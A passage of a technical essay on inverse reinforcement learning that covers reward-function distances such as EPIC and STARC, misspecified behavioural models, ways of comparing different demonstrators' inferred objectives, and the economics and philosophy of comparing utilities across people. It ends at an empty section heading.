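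The distances can still rank rewards, as Skalse and colleagues point out, but they can't serve as measurements. A researcher who inferred reward functions for two surgeons and found a distance of 0.9 would have no grounds for saying that the surgeons want different things. One remedy is to include a pair whose correct distance is known. If a surgeon's reward function and a shaped copy of it are also 0.9 apart, 0.9 is the noise level, and only distances well above it are evidence of a difference.

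### How much damage a wrong behavioural model does

A distance with these properties can also measure how far an inferred objective is from the real one when the researcher misunderstands how the demonstrator makes choices. Skalse and Abate use STARC for this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, in the version that picks the smallest equivalent reward and gives distances from 0 to 1. They call a behavioural model ε-robust to another way of behaving if a researcher who assumes the model while watching someone who behaves the other way always infers a reward function within ε of the true one.

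For the two noisy models, this holds exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model would predict for some reward function within ε of her own. For the driver who has forgotten that the back road reopened, the error is the distance between the dislike that the model infers and what she really wants, which may be large. By contrast, the model of perfect optimality isn't robust to anything when ε is below some threshold, because even when the model is correct, it leaves candidate reward functions that rank policies differently.

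Being wrong about α, the driver's consistency, is harmless because it makes the inferred rewards too large or too small by a common factor, which leaves the STARC distance at 0. But Skalse and Abate prove that, if actions affect what happens next, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities, even if only one action in one state is affected. Both results apply to the optimal model and to the two noisy ones.

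Errors in the discount factor do this damage because shaping that is harmless under one discount factor can reverse the best choice under another. When the two discount factors are close, though, this takes extreme rewards. If the taxi driver's discount factor is 0.9 and the researcher believes it is 0.89, a machine using the inferred rewards on her behalf would choose the toll road only if the inferred reward for the road out of the village were below −120. If the researcher had assumed that no reward exceeds 20 in size, the back road would have kept at least 1.0 of its original advantage of 1.2. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates in this way might avoid their negative results, provided the true reward function is still among them. They also describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated, but this overstates the result, because by their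 own formula unrelated reward functions are 0.71 apart and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If we divide the driver's rewards by 100, she takes the back road 50.3% of the time, and if we also reverse their signs, she takes it 49.7% of the time. The two reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1, but it would take about 110,000 recorded trips for such a small departure from 50% to exceed two standard errors. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model, including both noisy ones, has this problem, and that setting a minimum size for the rewards doesn't solve it. The driver loses everything at stake in her choice of road, but that is only 0.012 in her own units. STARC divides rewards by their size so that scale doesn't matter, which also makes a faint preference count as much as a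 strong one.

All of these results describe the worst case and don't measure how often it occurs. Skalse cites a 2021 empirical study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. So improving the behavioural model is still worthwhile, even without a guarantee.

### How much STARC settles

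Skalse and colleagues describe their work as "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between reward functions. Their uniqueness result supports this claim, because it shows that any distance that bounds worst-case regret from above and below, in their sense, is equivalent to STARC.

Two STARC distances can be equivalent up to constant factors and still disagree about which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one. The STARC distances in the last row of the random-environment table, which are all those except the ones without rescaling, have correlations with regret ranging from 0.707 to 0.873. The theory doesn't determine which to use, and Skalse and colleagues call their own experiments on this point indicative but not conclusive.

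The constants are mostly unknown, but for one distance in the family we can read U off the proof. If we rescale by the gap between the best and worst policies and take the largest difference on any transition as the distance, U is 2/(1 − γ), or 20 with a discount factor of 0.9. The two reward functions that disagree about the coast road are 0.35 apart on this measure, so the theorem limits the loss to 7 times the gap between the best and worst policies. This bound doesn't help, because the loss can never exceed the gap itself. The actual worst case was about half the gap. For L, the proof shows only that some positive number exists, and it may be very small in environments where the agent has little influence on events.

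The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions. The distance can still be estimated in continuous environments such as Reacher, but the proof does not cover them, and the estimates so far have not been accurate. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition of regret is demanding and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. Their definition counts every swap of policies that does not lower the score under the wrong reward function, including many swaps that no training process would ever make.

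The dependence on a single environment matters most when comparing demonstrators. Skalse and colleagues don't regard it as a serious limitation, because anyone who plans to use a learned reward in a new environment can sample from that environment and compute the distance there. This works well for an engineer who knows where the machine will operate. But two drivers who learned in different cities have no shared environment to use, and in the trade-fair example changing one probability was enough to move the distance from 0 to its maximum.

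## Comparing the objectives of different demonstrators

The distance between two inferred reward functions doesn't show why they differ. Suppose one taxi driver takes the back road on 77% of a long record of trips, and another takes it on 12 of 20 trips. Under the Boltzmann model with α = 1, the inferred reward for the toll road is 1.2 lower than for the back road for the first driver and 0.4 lower for the second. The difference between 1.2 and 0.4 could have several causes.

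- **Goals.** The second driver minds the toll less.
- **Skill.** She minds it just as much but chooses less consistently, with an α of 0.34.
- **Beliefs or circumstances.** She thinks the road out of the village costs 2.9 instead of 2, because nobody told her that the roadworks have ended. Or her firm refunds part of the toll, so the toll road costs her 4.2 instead of 5.
- **Chance.** She has the same habits as the first driver. Someone who takes the back road 77% of the time will take it on 12 or fewer of 20 trips about 7% of the time. Some IRL algorithms also have random steps, so two runs on the same trips can return different rewards.

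Only a difference in goals is a difference in objectives. Choices at one junction can't separate these explanations, but choices at more junctions sometimes can. Suppose the first driver picks the better of two free roads at another junction 88% of the time. The second driver will pick it about 66% of the time if she is less consistent everywhere, but 88% of the time if she only minds tolls less. EPIC and STARC will not treat lower consistency everywhere as a difference, because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

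Differences in skill are often specific to particular actions. A trainee surgeon with an unsteady hand may avoid a quick movement because she would probably fail at it. In effect, her actions have different transition probabilities from an experienced surgeon's, and a researcher who uses the same probabilities for both will conclude that she dislikes the movement. Ignoring the scale of the reward functions doesn't correct this error.

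### One reward function per person

The most direct design infers a reward function for each person as a weighted sum of features and compares the weights. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, call shared features crucial to a meaningful comparison. One reason is that weights depend on units, so −0.1 per minute and −6 per hour express the same dislike of driving. Gimelfarb and colleagues train one neural network to produce the features for all demonstrators, with a separate set of weights for each. They then look for the mix of demonstrators whose weights have the smallest expected squared distance from those of a new task. This is a distance between objectives, but their data already include the rewards, and they tested the method on mathematical functions and a simulated supply chain rather than on people.

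Features also need to mean the same thing to everyone. Two people who care equally about fairness may want different things if one understands it as balanced give and take and the other as an equal division of work. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore use two steps. People who know the domain first compare options by one value at a time, for example by saying which of two routes is more sustainable, and the algorithm fits a reward function to each value. It then infers from each agent's own choices how much weight that agent gives to each value. The reward functions and weights together rank the options, and this ranking is the agent's value system.

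In their example, a short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For an agent who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway. She therefore takes the motorway, even though she cares more about efficiency and the city route is more efficient.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat two descriptions of a value system as equivalent if they rank all the options in the same order. With only these two routes, everyone who gives efficiency less than about 73% of the weight prefers the motorway. An agent who cares only about sustainability and one who gives efficiency 70% would therefore count as having the same value system, until a third route was added that they ranked differently. The definition can show whether two value systems differ but not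 by how much. Comparing the weights directly would give a number, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that weights depend on the units of the values.

They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network modelled on Shanghai, and left testing how well the model fits real people to future work. In the road network, the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. If the quick routes also save fuel, a driver's choice of those routes doesn't show whether she cares about time or fuel.

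*Learning From Diverse Experts* (2025) also separates several criteria from each expert's preferences among them. The method infers a list of rewards for each expert, one per criterion, and penalises differences between the lists. This encourages a shared understanding of the criteria, so a machine can later serve someone with a new combination of preferences.

The same penalty makes the method poor at measuring disagreement. Suppose separate estimates of one reward are −1 for one expert and −3 for another. If we choose two new values that minimise the squared changes plus λ times the squared gap between them, the gap shrinks from 2 to 2/(1 + 2λ), which is 0.67 when λ = 1. The resulting gap reflects the choice of λ as much as the difference between the experts.

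### Groups of demonstrators and a common reward

When there are many demonstrators and few demonstrations from each, researchers can't estimate every reward function separately. In 2011, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues proposed clustering demonstrations by intention. As Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, this approach assumes that the demonstrations come from several intentions, each with its own reward function, and treats all demonstrations in a cluster as coming from the same intention.

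A common way to find such clusters is to start with a guess at each reward function, work out how probable each recording is under each one, refit the reward functions with those probabilities as weights, and repeat. Suppose drivers in one cluster take the back road 77% of the time and drivers in the other take the toll road 77% of the time. If the clusters are equally large, a driver who takes the back road on four of five trips has about a 97% probability of belonging to the first. A driver who takes each road half the time fits neither cluster. She may have a third intention, or belong to one of the two and choose carelessly. Clustering single trips instead of drivers would allow one person to have different intentions on different days.

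Noothigattu and colleagues assume instead that all demonstrators, whom they call teachers, share an underlying reward function and deviate from it at random. Each reward function is a weighted sum of d features. Teacher i has the weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where w* is the common set of weights and ηᵢ is the teacher's deviation. Each teacher acts optimally for her own weights. The aim is to find a policy that does well under w*, which nobody observes.

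Their guarantee has two parts. The first compares the learned policy with the uniform mixture, which picks one teacher's policy at random and follows it for the whole trajectory. If maximum-entropy IRL matches the average features of the recordings closely enough, the learned policy's return under w* will be within ε of the mixture's, with probability 1 − δ, as long as the number of teachers is at least

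72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

and the recordings are long enough. Take 5 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 1, when no return can exceed about 22. For 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 133,000 teachers, each recorded for 40 steps. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound covers the worst case. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, and mention an earlier system for ethical dilemmas that used data from 1.3 million people.

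According to the second part, the uniform mixture does nearly as well under w* as the best policy, on average over the deviations. This requires the deviations in different weights to be independent and very large ones to be rare (their squares must be sub-exponential). The shortfall grows with the size of the deviations and the number of features. It doesn't shrink to zero as the number of teachers grows, because some of them follow policies that are bad under w*.

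Noothigattu and colleagues prove that sometimes no method can find the best policy from so many teachers. Suppose time and comfort matter equally under the common reward w*. One road is fairly good on both, a second is excellent for time and slightly bad for comfort, and a third is the reverse. The first road is the best under w*, but random deviations lead many drivers to prefer one of the others. The features can be set so that exactly a third of the drivers take each road. With two more features, a different common reward makes a different road the best, and the drivers still split into equal thirds. Because the split is the same under both common rewards, a method could not distinguish them even with unlimited data.

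This design can't tell us whether two people want different things, because it counts every difference between them as noise. A driver who is afraid of motorways becomes an inaccurate version of everyone else. (Whether people's rewards can be averaged at all is a separate problem.)

### Skill that looks like a goal

Castro, Li and Zhang, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (written in 2011 and published unrevised in 2019), assume that all the demonstrators have the same objective but that some are better at achieving it. From a year of GPS data on 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou, they used the weekdays of one month and ranked the drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger. They then looked for a single reward function that puts the ranks in the right order with the largest possible gaps between them.

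The weaker drivers supply information that the best ones don't. If an expert always takes the best of three roads, her behaviour doesn't show which of the other two is worse, but a ranking of less skilled drivers can. Castro and colleagues illustrate this on a 16-by-16 grid in which even rows are better than odd rows, a difference the optimal policy doesn't reveal. Their method recovered the difference from demonstrations from four ranks, and its policies did at least 20% better than those of an older method that learned from the expert alone.

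Ranking the drivers also assumes they share a goal. A driver who spends half the day without a passenger may be bad at finding them, or may like long breaks. Castro and colleagues' method would treat her breaks as a mistake and learn that breaks are undesirable. Since it fits one reward function to all drivers, it can't measure the distance between their objectives.

The opposite error is to treat a difference in skill as a difference in goals. An experiment in Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021), *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can happen. In a 15-second browser game, about five targets appear at random each second, and the player has one second to touch each target with the mouse cursor before it vanishes. Rucker and colleagues picked a high performer and a low performer from 100 candidates. In two games, the high performer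 touched 64 and 58 targets, and the low performer touched 20 and 21. Every target was worth one point, so the two presumably had the same goal.

The IRL method assumes that the player is optimal. It looks for a reward function whose best policy resembles the player's behaviour in six features: where on the screen touches happen (two features), the cursor's speed, direction and acceleration at each touch, and how often no target is touched. The model doesn't include limits on how fast the player can move, so if the low performer misses a target because he can't reach it in time, the method can only explain the miss by giving the target a low reward.

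Rucker and colleagues then used the learned rewards to set the points in other people's games. They recruited players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played an ordinary game, then one in which a target's value depended on the learned reward and was shown by how much of the target's centre was filled in. Performance was the number of targets touched, regardless of value. The algorithm gives different results on different runs, so Rucker and colleagues kept two reward functions for each demonstrator. The table gives the average number of targets touched in the second game and the no-touch feature of the computer policy trained on each reward. A low value of this feature means the policy touches many targets.

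| Source of the points | No-touch feature | Targets touched, experiment 1 | Targets touched, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High performer, reward 1 | 18.9 | 35.1 | 33.4 |
| High performer, reward 2 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Low performer, reward 1 | 19.4 | 33.0 | 35.1 |
| Low performer, reward 2 | 25.5 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| One point for every target | 16.9 | 31.9 | 33.1 |

In the first experiment, with 1,078 players, only the high performer's reward 1 gave a statistically significant improvement over the ordinary game (p = 0.035). But Rucker and colleagues had recruited the groups at different times. When they randomly assigned 2,021 players in the second experiment, that reward's advantage fell from 3.2 targets to 0.3. The only significant improvement came from the low performer's reward 1 (p = 0.034). They did not correct this p-value for testing four rewards, and a standard correction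 would raise it to about 0.14. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that rewards learned from a better player are better for teaching.

They also edited the rewards before showing them to players, removing negative values and capping the highest. They acknowledge that the edited rewards no longer lead to the behaviour the originals were fitted to. The players' results therefore test what the algorithm learned even less directly.

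The no-touch column is the most useful part of the table for comparing demonstrators. The two players' behaviour differs by 2.4 on this feature (22.5 for the high performer and 24.9 for the low performer). The policies for the high performer's two rewards differ by 6.3, and those for the low performer's by 6.1. Across all six features, policies learned from the same player are about 6.7 apart on average, and policies learned from different players about 4.4. A researcher who ran the algorithm only once for each player could have found almost any difference between them, depending on the runs. If Rucker and colleagues kept these rewards because they contrasted, runs typically vary less than this. These are distances between behaviours, and the study did not measure a distance between the rewards themselves.

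### Estimating skill and preferences together

A method that estimates both skill and goals doesn't have to assume that demonstrators are equal in either. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) defines expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best fit one's own objective. Its method uses the maximum-entropy model and measures skill by β, which corresponds to 1/α. A β near 0 means the person nearly always takes the best action, and a high β means their choices are nearly random. The method starts with possible combinations of β and preference weights, and updates the probability of each with Bayes' rule as the person acts.

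The first test used 300 simulated cases in which a robot crosses an area with roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. When the demonstrator's skill was fixed at a wrong level, the regret from the inferred preferences was about 100 times as large as when skill and preferences were estimated together. The errors in skill level were deliberately large, such as treating a highly skilled person as a novice.

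In the earlier finding, misjudging a demonstrator's consistency only rescaled her rewards. Here it changes the proportions of the weights, because Carreno-Medrano and colleagues require the weights to add up to 1, so they can't all grow or shrink to absorb an error in β. This convention also affects what β means. Doubling all the weights can be exactly offset by a change in β, so a person who cares little about the task is indistinguishable from one who cares a lot but is clumsy.

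They then applied the method to six people from an earlier study. Each had marked preferred roads and restricted areas on the floor plan of a simulated warehouse, then steered a robot through the warehouse by remote control. The method had only one recording per person and chose among 95 combinations of skill and preferences.

| User | β | Weight on a short path | Weight on avoiding restricted areas | Weight on using roads | Steps taken |
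|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 148 |
| 02 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 130 |
| 06 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 162 |
| 07 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 132 |
| 05 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.34 | 168 |
| 08 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 176 |

All three users with a low β seem to care about restricted areas, while the three with a high β hardly seem to care. The less skilled users may really have had different priorities, but user 07's data suggest another explanation. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues report that these data fit either a skilled user who doesn't care about roads or an unskilled one who doesn't care about restricted areas. The figures in the table average over both accounts, and are consistent with a mix of about 80% unskilled (β = 1, weights of 0.67, 0 and 0.33) and 20% skilled (β = 0.3, weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0).

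We can compare these two accounts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. It is 0.80 for the two accounts of user 07 and 0.77 for users 01 and 05, whose weights look clearly different in the table. So the uncertainty about one person is nearly as large as the apparent difference between two people. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used cosine similarity in their simulations to compare inferred weights with the true ones, but for the human users they compared only weights and behaviour.

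The users also acted in different environments, because each had drawn their own roads and restricted areas. User 08 never entered a restricted area, yet has a weight of 0 on avoiding them. If the user's roads led around the restricted areas, following the roads would have been enough to stay out, and the recording would contain no evidence of whether the user cared about avoiding them.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues checked the inferred preferences by computing the best path for each user's weights. These paths were shorter than the recorded ones, changed direction less often, and mostly broke fewer of the user's own rules. We would expect this if the users were clumsy, but also if they took detours for reasons that the three features leave out. Someone who steered wide of the shelves to be safe would get a high β, and the computed path would remove her detour as if it were a mistake. Carreno-Medrano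 and colleagues name this dependence on the choice of features as a limitation.

### Steps of a fair comparison

None of these human studies measured a distance between two people's reward functions. A researcher could do so for two drivers or two surgeons as follows.

1. Choose one set of features for both people before looking at the results, in the same units, and check that both understand them in the same way.
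2. Record both in the same environment, with the same equipment and the same information. Where that is impossible, give each person's model the options and probabilities that she actually faced.
3. Use the same behavioural model for both, and estimate each person's consistency instead of assuming it.
4. Record each person several times, infer a reward function from each recording separately, and run the algorithm more than once on each.
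5. Measure the distances between reward functions from different recordings of the same person, then those between the two people, using a distance that ignores scaling and shaping. The distance within one person is the baseline.

The baseline allows a simple correction if the distance is of the straight-line kind, like EPIC or a STARC distance that uses the L2 norm. Let V₁ and V₂ measure how widely each person's rescaled reward functions scatter around their own average. The average squared distance between the two people is then

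(squared distance between the two averages) + V₁ + V₂

The average squared distance between two independent results is 2V₁ for the first person and 2V₂ for the second. Subtracting half of each from the average squared distance between the two people's results leaves only the squared distance between their averages. Gimelfarb and colleagues' criterion has the same structure, with a squared distance between average weights plus a term for uncertainty.

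Suppose the typical distance is 0.5 between two surgeons, 0.4 within the first and 0.3 within the second. The corrected squared distance is 0.25 − (0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.125, so their averages are about 0.35 apart. If the distances within each surgeon had also been 0.5, the corrected distance would be zero.

With only a few recordings, a remainder of 0.35 could still be due to chance. The researcher can check by reassigning the surgeon labels and recomputing the corrected distance. Ten recordings, five from each surgeon, can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the true division gives the largest distance, the probability of that happening by chance is below 1%.

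The repeated results have to come from separate recordings. Running the algorithm twice on the same data, as in Rucker and colleagues' study, shows how much the results vary because of randomness in the algorithm, but not because of randomness in the person's behavior. Recordings from a single afternoon may be too similar, because a surgeon who is tired will be tired in all of them.

The correction removes differences due to chance, but not stable differences in skill, beliefs or circumstances, which recur in every recording. The researcher has to change those directly and record again. If the second taxi driver thinks the roadworks are still there, someone can tell her that they have ended. If her inferred rewards then move to within the baseline distance of the first driver's, the original difference probably came from her belief. The researcher can test for a lack of practice in the same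 way, by training the less experienced surgeon and repeating the comparison, although training may also change what she wants.

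## Comparing how strongly different people prefer things

Reward distances such as EPIC and STARC discard scale, so they show whether two people rank options alike but not whether one cares more than the other. A machine that has to serve both people also needs a measure of how much each would gain or lose.

Suppose two taxi drivers share a car and must agree on one of four weekly rotas. From their past choices, a researcher infers these utilities:

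| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With equal weight on each rota, the Pearson distance between the two rows is 0.88. The drivers therefore disagree more than two people with unrelated preferences, whose distance would be 0.71. Multiplying driver 1's row by 100 changes neither this distance nor her choices, so we can't tell from her choices whether her preferences are much stronger or much weaker than driver 2's.

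### Can evidence settle the question?

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Lionel Robbins (1932) attacked a popular argument for redistribution. According to that argument, the more income someone has, the less she values an extra pound, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted the premise, which concerns one person's choices, but denied that the conclusion follows, because it requires comparing different people's satisfaction.

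If two observers disagree about whether someone prefers one thing to another at given prices, they can ask her or watch what she does. They can't settle in the same way whether one person gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than another gets from £2,000. Each person may claim to get more, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins remarked that testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". He concluded that ranking one person's preference above another's is a value judgement. On this view, no one can refute a man who believes that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction as others from the same income. The assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction is also a convention, though Robbins was happy to adopt it.

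The economist John Harsanyi was more optimistic. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) saw no reason to dismiss as meaningless a judgement such as which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. We make these judgements through empathy, by imagining ourselves in the friend's position with the friend's tastes instead of our own. Harsanyi wrote a person's utility as a function V(position, personal characteristics), which is the same for everyone because the characteristics account for all differences in taste. We know V only roughly and will often misjudge people from other cultures, but mistaken judgements are still meaningful. He allowed that empathy may fail completely when we try to tell whether admirers of an obscure form of abstract art truly enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

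Harsanyi also had an answer to the man who favours his own caste. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he argued that if two people are alike in everything we can observe, supposing that they differ in their capacity for satisfaction violates the rules of inductive reasoning. He admitted that the argument is weaker when the people differ observably, as two demonstrators with different objectives always do.

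Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, objects that psychology might explain how a person came to like Mozart without measuring how well her preferences are satisfied compared with someone else's. Narens and Luce (1983) argue that when two people come to agree about whose preference is stronger, their agreement is probably not evidence that the preferences are really comparable.

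### Adding utilities

Harsanyi's 1955 paper also contains a theorem about combining people's preferences. Mongin (1994) states it as follows. Suppose that each person's choices among gambles fit a utility function, and that an impartial planner's choices do too. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is. Then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

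u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b

The second assumption means that the planner's utility for a gamble depends only on the expected utility it gives each person. Tossing a coin to choose between two gambles gives each person the average of the two gambles' expected utilities, and the planner's utility must average in the same way. The same holds for mixtures with other odds, so the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant. To make all the weights positive, we must also assume that the planner prefers any option that someone prefers and no one opposes.

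Only the ratio of the two drivers' weights matters. If driver 1's utilities count w times as much as driver 2's, rota A scores w and rota B scores 0.05w + 1. B is better if w is below about 1.053, and A is better if it is above. D can't win, because both drivers prefer B. C can't win either, because driver 2 likes B just as much as C and driver 1 likes B slightly more. The demonstrations therefore rule out two of the four rotas, but the choice between A and B depends on w.

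*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for many people, and uses it to reject adding a separate term for equality to the AI's utility function. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.) Someone who accepts this argument still has to choose the weights. John Broome, whose view Nebel summarises, thinks we compare people's benefits by choosing these weights. When we decide that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also deciding how the two benefits compare. This fits Robbins's claim that the comparison involves a value judgement, though Broome doesn't conclude that people's benefits are incomparable.

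Another objection, which Harsanyi attributes to Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls, is that utilities inferred from gambles reflect only a person's attitude to gambling. Driver 1's utility of 0.05 for B means she would give up a guaranteed B for a gamble with more than a 5% chance of A and D otherwise. She may care little for B, or she may enjoy taking risks. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that Amartya Sen also criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics.

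### What different social judgements require

Sen showed that different social judgements need different kinds of comparison. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, explain that he and Kevin Roberts classified the possibilities by how freely we can change people's utility numbers without losing information. Three of them matter for the rotas:

| Judgement | What must be comparable | Changes that make no difference |
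|---|---|---|
| Both drivers prefer B to D | Nothing | Any that keep each driver's own order |
| B gives a larger total than A | Gains and losses | Moving either driver's zero point, or rescaling both by the same factor |
| The worse-off driver does better under B than under A | Levels | Any increasing change applied equally to both drivers |

Adding 1 to all of driver 2's utilities shows the difference between the last two. B's total is still 0.05 higher than A's, but the lower of the two drivers' utilities rises from 0 to 1 under A and stays at 0.05 under B. A rule that favours the worse-off driver therefore switches from B to A.

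At best, IRL shows how strong a person's preferences are relative to each other, but not relative to anyone else's. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, and Sen proved in 1970 that adding the relative strengths of each person's preferences isn't enough to escape this result. Argenziano and Gilboa quote a textbook's claim that going beyond this information takes "an increasing degree of pure faith".

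### How the choice of scale decides the result

Range normalisation can put people on a common scale without further evidence, by setting everyone's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. The drivers' utilities already have this form, so the totals are 1 for A and 1.05 for B, and B wins. Variance normalisation instead divides each driver's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.426 for driver 1 and 0.5 for driver 2. A then scores 1/0.426 = 2.35 and B scores 0.05/0.426 + 1/0.5 = 2.12, so A wins, even though the drivers' choices are the same in both calculations.

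*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* discusses these two methods and several others. Applied to the drivers, they give the following weights and results:

| What the method makes equal for both drivers | Weight of driver 1 relative to driver 2 | Chosen rota |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus average | 0.68 | B |
| Best minus worst (range) | 1.00 | B |
| Variance | 1.17 | A |
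| Average difference between two options | 1.31 | A |
| Average distance from the median | 1.90 | A |
| Average minus worst | 1.90 | A |

Sen pointed out that the symmetry that makes range normalisation look fair is shared by other methods, such as setting each person's worst option to 0 and the sum over all options to 1. This has the same effect as the last row of the table. Range normalisation also ignores everything between the two extremes. If one person finds half of all options perfect and the other half terrible, while another barely distinguishes between most options but finds one perfect and one terrible, the first person's preferences will override the second's in most everyday choices.

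Hausman argued, without appealing to fairness, that setting everyone's best and worst to 1 and 0 is the only correct rule if a person's welfare is just the satisfaction of her preferences. Two people who each have everything they want are then equally well off, because nothing else could make one better off than the other. The scale must cover everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the four rotas, so someone who can imagine greater bliss counts as worse off than a less imaginative person in the same position. Hausman took such results as a reason to reject this theory of welfare, not the rule. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman fails to show that the rule is the only one available, and that Hausman's ethical standard for comparisons, if correct, would undermine other plausible theories of welfare too.

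One argument for equalising the variance of people's utilities is that it gives everyone an equal say. We can treat each person's utilities as the coordinates of a point, with one coordinate per option. Someone who is indifferent between all options lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal, and has no influence on which option has the highest total. We can therefore give people an equal say by placing them all at the same distance from that line. If we measure straight-line distance, they all have the same variance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, they have the same range, and if we add up the differences, they have the same average distance from the median. *Statistical normalization methods* favours variance, partly because a separate argument based on voting power supports it, but acknowledges that straight-line distance isn't obviously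 the right choice.

EPIC rescales rewards in the same way before comparing them. Adding two people's rescaled rewards and treating the sum as a compromise would amount to variance normalisation, and the coverage distribution would help determine how much each person counts.

The result also depends on which options are listed. If someone proposes a fifth rota that both drivers find as good as A, the standard deviations become 0.482 and 0.490, and B now beats A by 2.14 to 2.07. Driver 2 can also get B by lying. If he pretends to dislike C as much as D, his standard deviation falls to 0.433 and B beats A by 2.43 to 2.35. A demonstrator who knew how a machine would use his choices could do the same by avoiding C. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation can avoid either problem if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person decide everything.

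Normalising again for each new set of options can also make the group's preferences cyclic. With only two options, range normalisation gives every driver who isn't indifferent one vote. If three drivers rank the rotas A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Fixing each person's scale once, over all the options she might ever face, avoids such cycles, but someone must decide which options to include and how much each one counts.

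### Where a common scale could come from

Money offers a common unit. Suppose driver 1 would pay £40 a week to have A instead of D, and driver 2 would pay £20 to have B instead of D. Measuring in pounds makes w equal to 2, so A wins. But if driver 1 is much richer, £40 may matter less to her than £20 does to him. Robbins noted that the theory of markets never needs to compare different people's satisfaction. A customer compares a sixpenny loaf with the other things she could buy for sixpence, not with the baker's satisfaction at receiving it. Time has a similar problem as a unit, even though everyone has the same number of hours in a day. An extra hour at the depot matters little to a driver who would spend it reading anyway, and a great deal to one who has to collect his children.

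We could also look at what people are willing to give up more generally, such as evenings at home. This measures how strongly they desire something, but Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, warned that satisfaction is not always proportional to desire, partly because people misjudge what they will enjoy. A driver may give up three evenings a week for a rota that he turns out to hate. Another may want a rota just as badly but have no evenings to give up because he already works every night. We therefore learn little about who would benefit more by comparing their sacrifices.

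The third possibility is to assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Suppose that, in repeated choices against D, driver 1 picks A 88% of the time and driver 2 picks B 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with α = 1 for both, these preferences have strengths of 2 and 1, so w is 2 and A wins. But if driver 2 chooses at the end of a night shift and his α is only 0.5, his preference also has a strength of 2, so w is 1 and B wins. Assuming equal noise would therefore give a tired or careless person's preferences too little weight, however much was at stake for him.

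A related proposal compares people's preferences using the smallest difference that each person can notice. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out that the standard model of choice assumes that people notice every difference, however small. Once we drop this assumption, people's choices determine their utilities almost uniquely, and the smallest noticeable difference could serve as a common unit. The paper adds that this doesn't mean we should use it. A wine taster who can tell fifty wines apart would have more steps on her scale than a casual drinker who can tell five apart, but she doesn't necessarily enjoy the best bottle ten times as much.

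### Compromise without a common scale

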